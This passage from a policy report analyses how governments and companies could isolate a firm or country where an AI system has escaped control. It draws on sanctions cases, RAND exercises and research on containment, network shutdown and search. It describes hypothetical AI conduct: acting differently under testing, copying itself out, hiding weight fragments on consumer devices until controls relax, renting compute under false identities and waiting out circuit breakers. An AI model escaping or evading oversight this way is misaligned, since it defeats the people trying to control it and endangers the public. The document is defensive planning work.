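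A government can also ask an operator to hold a model back before release, when there are no customers to disconnect. In late June 2026, OpenAI agreed to the US government's request to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The Cursor plan and the blocks on China involve suppliers refusing to serve a customer, so they test how well a supplier can keep a customer away from its model. A customer that loses access still has its computers, its staff and any models it already runs itself.

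Microsoft's two suspensions are closer to outsiders cutting off an operator, because both targets lost services they needed to run their business. Amsterdam Trade Bank is the closest match, since it lost its email and was about to lose its cloud computing. But the bank was already under heavy sanctions and had no AI system to control. No cloud company in the seven cases switched off the machines of an AI developer that wanted to keep running.

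Anthropic obeyed an order that it publicly called a misunderstanding, and it had strong legal reasons to do so. It also still controlled the model, and if it had lost that control, the same letter might have had no effect, however willing the company was to comply.

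## Planning to isolate a firm or country with an AI out of control

As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet had to isolate a firm or country because people lost control of an AI system there. Past cut-offs suggest what steps to take, in what order, and where each is likely to go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how complete the isolation must be.

### Detecting the failure and finding its source

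In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mainly on developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, but a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Major cyber incidents are also hard to tell from routine ones in their early stages, according to RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*.

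Planners could base the trigger for isolation on the scale of the harm. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does less economic damage than the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty, and a "strict" one ends in human extinction. Isolation is a plan for the bounded kind, but these categories describe outcomes, so on the first day an official would have to guess which one the incident would become.

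The response also depends on who or what is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with groups of 11 to 14 people, including current and former officials, who played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

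The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan. If an AI system had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, which would be very hard to get during a mobilisation against China. They found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

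A reasonable compromise would be for the authorities to isolate suspect data centres at once, since this is easy to reverse, and hold back the wider cut-off until they know the source. If this fails, it will probably be because finding the source takes too long. Participants in the exercise were given the answer after a week, while OpenAI needed nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. An exercise like this can show what officials would ask for in a crisis, but not whether the measures would work.

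Planners also need to know what kind of failure they face. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, systems interact too fast for people to intervene, much as automated traders can in a market crash. Gruetzemacher recommends responding with circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly. In an adversarial case, the system works against the people trying to stop it, so each measure should stay in place until someone has verified that the danger is over. A circuit breaker could fail here because a system that was trying to survive could wait for it to reset. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't yet explain how to tell the two cases apart.

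### Listing the links

The planner next needs a list of everything that connects the target to the outside, with the name of someone who can close each link.

| Link | Who can close it | What would keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' access to the hosted model | The operator | The operator's internal use of the model |
| Cloud accounts | The cloud company | Machines the target owns |
| Copies of the model | Whoever holds each copy | Copies that nobody has found |
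| Networks | Telecoms and network companies | Work inside the data centre |
| Suppliers | Each supplier | Installed chips, often for years; electricity until backup fuel runs out |
| Payments | Banks and payment firms | Anything already paid for |
| Staff and contractors | Employers and hiring platforms | What people know, and any passwords they keep |

Cutting many of these links would have little effect on a model that was already running. Huawei kept selling phones and base stations made with stockpiled chips for months or years, and an AI company's chips don't get used up. A ban on new chips or foreign payments might therefore take months to affect a model in the company's own data centre, while cutting the power or the network would affect it almost at once.

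Payments would matter more if a copy of the AI had escaped. It would have no data centre of its own, so it would have to steal computing power or rent it, and renting takes an account and money. It might also pay people to do things that software can't. The list should therefore have two parts, one for what the system needs where it is now and one for what a copy would need elsewhere.

Most published emergency plans concentrate on machines and networks. Gruetzemacher lists five things an uncontrolled AI would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. It would need all five to operate globally but might survive locally with only some of them. His measures don't include payments or contracts with suppliers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) deliberately leaves out nontechnical measures. In the RAND exercise,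 players wanted to work with companies to shut down robots and vehicles, treating the companies as partners rather than as suppliers who would stop serving a target.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the most attention to commercial links. It proposes tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, and restricting the equipment and materials that chip factories need. For emergencies, it suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance platforms such as Upwork, to stop an AI system from gathering resources.

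Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready each measure is. Tracking shipments faces no technical obstacle, but there is not yet even a working prototype of a chip that securely reports its own location. Most of the paper is about a planned halt agreed between governments, and the emergency measures are a short preliminary list in an appendix. The identity checks are also meant to catch an AI posing as a customer. It is easier for a bank or cloud provider to cut off a known company, but that wouldn't stop a copy of the AI that uses someone else's name.

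### Deciding who can give the order

The operator can act fastest, but a plan that relies on it alone can work only if the operator still controls its machines and wants to help.

A cloud company can suspend an account under its contract, and it may be the only outsider able to reach the machines running the model. But it risks a lawsuit if it acts too early, and Microsoft's experience with Amsterdam Trade Bank shows that a court in one country can order what another country's sanctions seem to forbid. Governments could make cloud companies less hesitant to suspend accounts by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify it and by protecting companies that act on that evidence in good faith.

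The European Commission has a regulatory power unusually well suited to this problem. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or to withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these requests with fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

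This power only covers the European market, though, and it works by ordering the provider to act. A model withdrawn from sale in Europe can still run in a data centre in Texas, and a recall does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. A fine also has little force against a company that can no longer comply. The power would be most useful early on, when a company still controls a model but hesitates to withdraw it.

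States can go further, but their powers depend on the target. The United States used export-control law to restrict Claude Fable 5 within hours, though nobody has tested that use of the law in court. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block a target's property and transactions during a national emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad. The act is therefore much better suited to use against a foreign AI company than an American one. EU sanctions need all 27 governments to agree, which can be slow.

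Chinese authorities are extending the country's general emergency system, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to AI. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development. Some international bodies could act without a new treaty. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The same arrangements might help regulators coordinate a payments cut-off, although that would be a new use for them.

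Estimates of how well any of these powers would work rest largely on judgement. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because it was so uncertain how effective the available legal measures would be.

The likely failure at this step is that the people with legal authority to cut a link can't do it themselves, and the people who can are waiting for an order. A plan can partly address this by naming both people for every link, along with their deputies, and by drafting the order in advance.

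### Choosing the notice period and the exemptions

Even a few hours' notice may be too long for the links through which a model could leave. Copying a one-terabyte model (eight trillion bits) over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The ten days' notice that the EU gave before its first SWIFT ban would allow more than a hundred copies over a single such connection.

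Notice is less dangerous for payments and supplies, where the main risk is stockpiling. It is also less necessary than it seems, because companies stop early when they expect a ban. Euro payments to the first excluded Russian banks, for example, fell by 99% before the deadline. But companies that stop early warn the target as clearly as a formal announcement would. A planner who wants surprise has to tell very few banks and suppliers, which will leave many others unprepared.

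Exemptions are harder to avoid. A hospital might run its patient records on the same cloud as the AI company, or use the company's model to read scans. *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2024) points out that a few providers now run most cloud services, so closing a whole cloud region would affect many customers with no connection to the incident.

An authority can leave a hospital's link open, or close it and give the hospital a replacement. Leaving it open is quicker, but other traffic can use it too, as other payments could with Gazprombank, and a copy of the model might get out that way. Replacing the link closes that route, but the replacement has to be arranged before the crisis. Players in the RAND exercise asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care for this reason.

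If the authorities can't separate the hospital's traffic from the rest, they will have to either cut off the hospital or let all the traffic through. Anthropic faced a milder form of this problem with Fable 5 and switched the model off for everyone. A hospital might be able to keep its local machines running but disconnect them from outside networks, with staff carrying urgent data by hand. Hospitals would have to practise this beforehand.

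### Making the cut

How much to shut down depends on how far the AI has spread. Gruetzemacher describes three classes of containment. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. In Class 1, the authorities shut down groups of data centres or cloud regions, disrupt networks and disable robots. In Class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply over a wide area, which could harm billions of people. He recommends using each class only when the incident would do more damage than the measure.

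Isolating a company might fall into Class 0 if the company runs the model at a single site, but it would more often fall into Class 1. Isolating a country would certainly fall into Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three.

The authorities can close the links one after another, starting with the cheapest to close, or all at once. The United States tightened its rules on Huawei in stages, and Huawei stockpiled between stages. If a model might copy itself, the authorities should close the networks, cloud accounts and remote log-ins at the same time. They can cut off payments and supplies afterwards, since doing that first would give a warning without stopping a copy from leaving.

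Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down an AI system that runs only in known data centres is technically fairly simple. They are unsure that anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers.

The obvious way to isolate a whole country is to close its internet connections, and Vermeer has examined how this might work on a global scale. Networks constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach, using the border gateway protocol. If the largest network companies all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.

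Another option is to attack the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are headquartered in the United States. If all the servers were taken down, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because other computers keep copies of the directory. A capable AI might not need names, since it could use the numerical addresses directly.

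Engineers could also disconnect cables. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Private connections and satellites would still carry some, and he considers it impossible to complete a full physical disconnection quickly enough to be useful.

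These results are less discouraging for a single country than for the whole internet. Governments have cut their own countries off from the internet, as Egypt's did in 2011, and Vermeer thinks orders to American network companies might separate the United States from the rest of the world. A country with few cables and a cooperative government would presumably be easier to isolate. If the government resisted, outsiders could close only their own ends of the cables and would have to deal with satellites and land borders separately.

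Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and ordinary buildings would protect many of the machines inside. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack. When the authorities know where the target is, he expects cutting the power to a cluster of data centres or a region would usually be better. His paper does not assess these local measures, which are the most useful options against a single company, so they still need to be studied.

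An order can also fail to arrive. Players in one run of the RAND exercise thought the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, and asked for a separate secure system. Gruetzemacher recommends designing circuit breakers that disconnect the link if they fail. That design is sensible for a data centre but would be dangerous for a power grid, where a false alarm could kill people.

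### Looking for other routes

A target whose known links have been cut may find others. Rerouted goods took one to four months to start reaching Russia, because traders first had to find buyers, open accounts and arrange transport. A copy of a model could reach a new host within hours, so the search for new links has to start at the same time as the cut.

Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing an AI system by its internet address, and perhaps by hidden watermarks in its text, but warn that the search could be effectively impossible. Past commercial cases suggest other places to look. Chinese developers allegedly reached Claude through false accounts, and chips that TSMC made for another customer ended up in Huawei's processors. Investigators should therefore also examine new customers who suddenly rent a lot of computing, resellers who can't name their clients, and companies that have recently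 changed owners.

Some copies of the AI may be inactive. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights and hides the pieces on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program restarts the system. The restarted system might run very slowly, because the devices would have to work together over ordinary connections, but it would have more information about how people responded the first time.

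This scenario is speculative, but planners would be likely to mistake a lack of visible activity for successful isolation. Analysts can check trade by comparing two countries' customs records or weighing the goods in a port. A stored copy of a model uses no electricity and creates no network traffic, so neither power bills nor network records would reveal it.

Vermeer discusses a specialised AI that would search for the escaped one and remove it. Gruetzemacher thinks such a tool would be more useful for clearing up after containment than for the first response. Both treat the tool as hypothetical, and it could itself get out of control.

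### Deciding when isolation is good enough, and reconnecting

Isolation can be good enough even if the AI survives. Gruetzemacher defines containment as ending the system's ability to operate freely, and treats removing the system, which he calls threat neutralisation, as a later step. The authorities could decide in advance what counts as good enough, for example that no known copy is running outside the isolated machines and that investigators have explained all unusual use of computing and money for several weeks. If they waited until the crisis to decide, everyone who wanted their service back would press them for a lower standard.

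The pressure to reconnect would be strong. Microsoft restored Nayara's service within days of suspending it, and Fable 5 came back after less than three weeks. Each extra day of isolation harms the target's customers, while the risk of reconnecting too early is uncertain and easy to play down.

If the authorities relax containment before removing the system, they may have to start over. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" to check them. Replacing the computers and network equipment would be the surest method, but he thinks governments would do this only if the damage were already enormous.

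Reconnecting can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. In 2021 a mistaken command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres, and the network failure kept the company's own engineers out of the systems they needed to repair, even when they went to the data centres in person. Carnegie Endowment's *Systemic Cyber Risk* puts the outage at six hours. Anyone who plans to disconnect a data centre should give repair staff a separate way in, with doors and log-ins that work when the network is down.

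### Testing the argument from past cut-offs

The case for using commercial cut-offs against an uncontrolled AI rests on three premises: that governments and companies can close a target's commercial links quickly, that a cut-off can achieve its purpose even if some traffic gets through, and that an uncontrolled AI depends on those links, so closing them would contain it.

The first premise is true for hosted models, cloud accounts and payments, but not for advanced chips or company ownership. In every case, the people who ordered the cut-off already knew the target's name.

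Whether the third premise holds depends on where the system is. An AI company depends on banks, suppliers and staff over a year, but the list of links suggests that a model in its data centre may not depend on them over a week. An escaped copy might need payments and cloud accounts immediately, but these would probably not be in the company's name.

The second premise applies least well to an AI out of control, because sanctions only have to raise the target's costs, while a system that can copy itself may need just one open link.

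Suppose a target has 1,000 links to the outside, and the authorities close each one with a probability of 99.9%. If the links fail independently, the chance that all of them are closed is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If authorities have a 99.9% chance of closing each of 1,000 links, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one link stays open. On average, one does. If all the links carried equal traffic, that would leave 0.1% of the original flow, which would make a trade ban very successful. To have a 99% chance of closing all 1,000 links, the authorities would need about a 99.999% chance of closing each one. With only ten links, a 99.9% chance for each would be enough, so reducing the number of links before a crisis may be easier than making each cut nearly perfect.

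It also matters whether the leak is one link left fully open or many links slowed down. If the authorities slowed a one-gigabit connection by 99.9%, copying the one-terabyte model over it would take about 93 days instead of 2.2 hours. If they instead closed 999 such connections but missed one, the same 0.1% of capacity would remain, but the model could still be copied out in 2.2 hours.

### Objections to the arithmetic

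The calculation assumes that each link is closed or missed independently of the others, which isn't true of real links. If 20 companies each controlled 50 of the 1,000 links, and each company had a 99.9% chance of closing all of its links and otherwise closed none, the chance that every link is closed would rise from 37% to 98%. The concentration of cloud services in a few companies could therefore make isolation easier.

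*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that important institutions relying on the same models or infrastructure may have correlated failures. One flaw in widely used network software could leave hundreds of links open at once. An adversarial system would also look for the weakest link, so an average failure rate may understate the danger.

A better objection is that a copy needs hardware to run on. A one-terabyte model needs roughly a terabyte of fast memory, about as much as a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Few homes or small offices have such a machine. If the owners of large groups of chips checked who was using them, an escaped copy might have nowhere to run.

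This makes the cloud companies' checks very important, but leaks can still do harm. A terabyte fits on an ordinary disk, which somebody can keep until they find or rent a suitable server. Developers can also compress models to run on less memory, usually with some loss of quality. The need for hardware limits how many copies can run at once more than how many can exist.

Third countries may behave differently as well. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan earned money from Western goods passing through them to Russia, while the danger fell on Ukraine, but a country that let in an uncontrolled AI might endanger itself. Players in all four runs of the RAND exercise thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital against a rogue AI, and suggested setting up a back channel to Beijing in advance.

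Other governments' willingness to cooperate would depend on whether they believed the warning. A government might suspect that a rival had invented the danger to stop a competitor. China could easily have thought so if the United States had justified its measures against Huawei in this way. A government might also want a powerful model enough to take the risk. Even a cooperative government can only stop the routes it knows about, and TSMC's unwitting sales show that a supplier willing to comply may know little about where its products go.

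Slowing the spread helps even if some copies escape. Suppose 100 copies are running outside the target, each makes an average of 0.5 new copies a day, and defenders remove 10% of the copies each day. The number then grows by 40% a day and reaches about 2,900 after ten days. If a cut-off reduces copying by 90%, each copy makes 0.05 new ones a day, fewer than the defenders remove. The number then shrinks by 5% a day, to about 60 after ten days.

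These figures are invented, but in general leakage is tolerable as long as the rate of copying stays below the rate of removal. In the example, the two rates are equal when 20% of the flow remains, because 20% of 0.5 is 0.1, the rate at which defenders remove copies. If defenders can't find any copies, no leakage is tolerable, and the cut-off only delays the spread.

One open link defeats containment if a single copy of the AI could do unacceptable harm or if nobody could find the copies. Otherwise, an incomplete cut-off combined with a good search could work, and money might do more good spent on finding copies than on closing the last few links.

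### Time, adaptation and harm to others

An AI that is out of control has to be isolated before it has prepared alternatives, whereas late sanctions can still achieve something because a country that trades freely one year can lose its trade the next. Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after a capable AI escapes control, when it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. After that, it may have copies elsewhere, and cutting the original links would achieve much less. Nobody knows how long this period would last, and with current detection times it could end before anyone had found the source.

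The target may also adapt faster than any company or government has. Huawei needed almost three years after the final deadline to release a new phone with an advanced chip made in China. An AI system could try thousands of network routes in an afternoon, but it could not build a chip factory that quickly. Its speed would help most with accounts, software and persuasion, and least with chips and electricity. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even an AI far more intelligent than people would still be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics.

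Huawei and the Russian government wanted to defeat the measures against them, but the staff of a company that had lost control of its AI might want to help. They would also know the system better than anyone outside. Cutting them off from their tools or from outside experts could slow the response, so a plan should keep a supervised channel open for the engineers while closing the company's other links. If a government lost control of its AI, officials might be just as useful, or they might hide the problem to avoid blame.

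Sanctions, unlike isolation, are meant to hurt, and governments accept some harm to bystanders in order to apply pressure. A hospital's losses put no pressure on an AI system, so when the aim is to isolate one, all harm to the target's customers is a drawback. Players in the RAND exercise wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy, but had no estimates to work with.

The harm a shutdown would do may decide whether anyone orders it in time. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will act more readily if they know that food, medicine and power would hold out during a shutdown. Some of the most useful preparation is therefore ordinary, such as a hospital testing whether it can work for a week without its main cloud provider.
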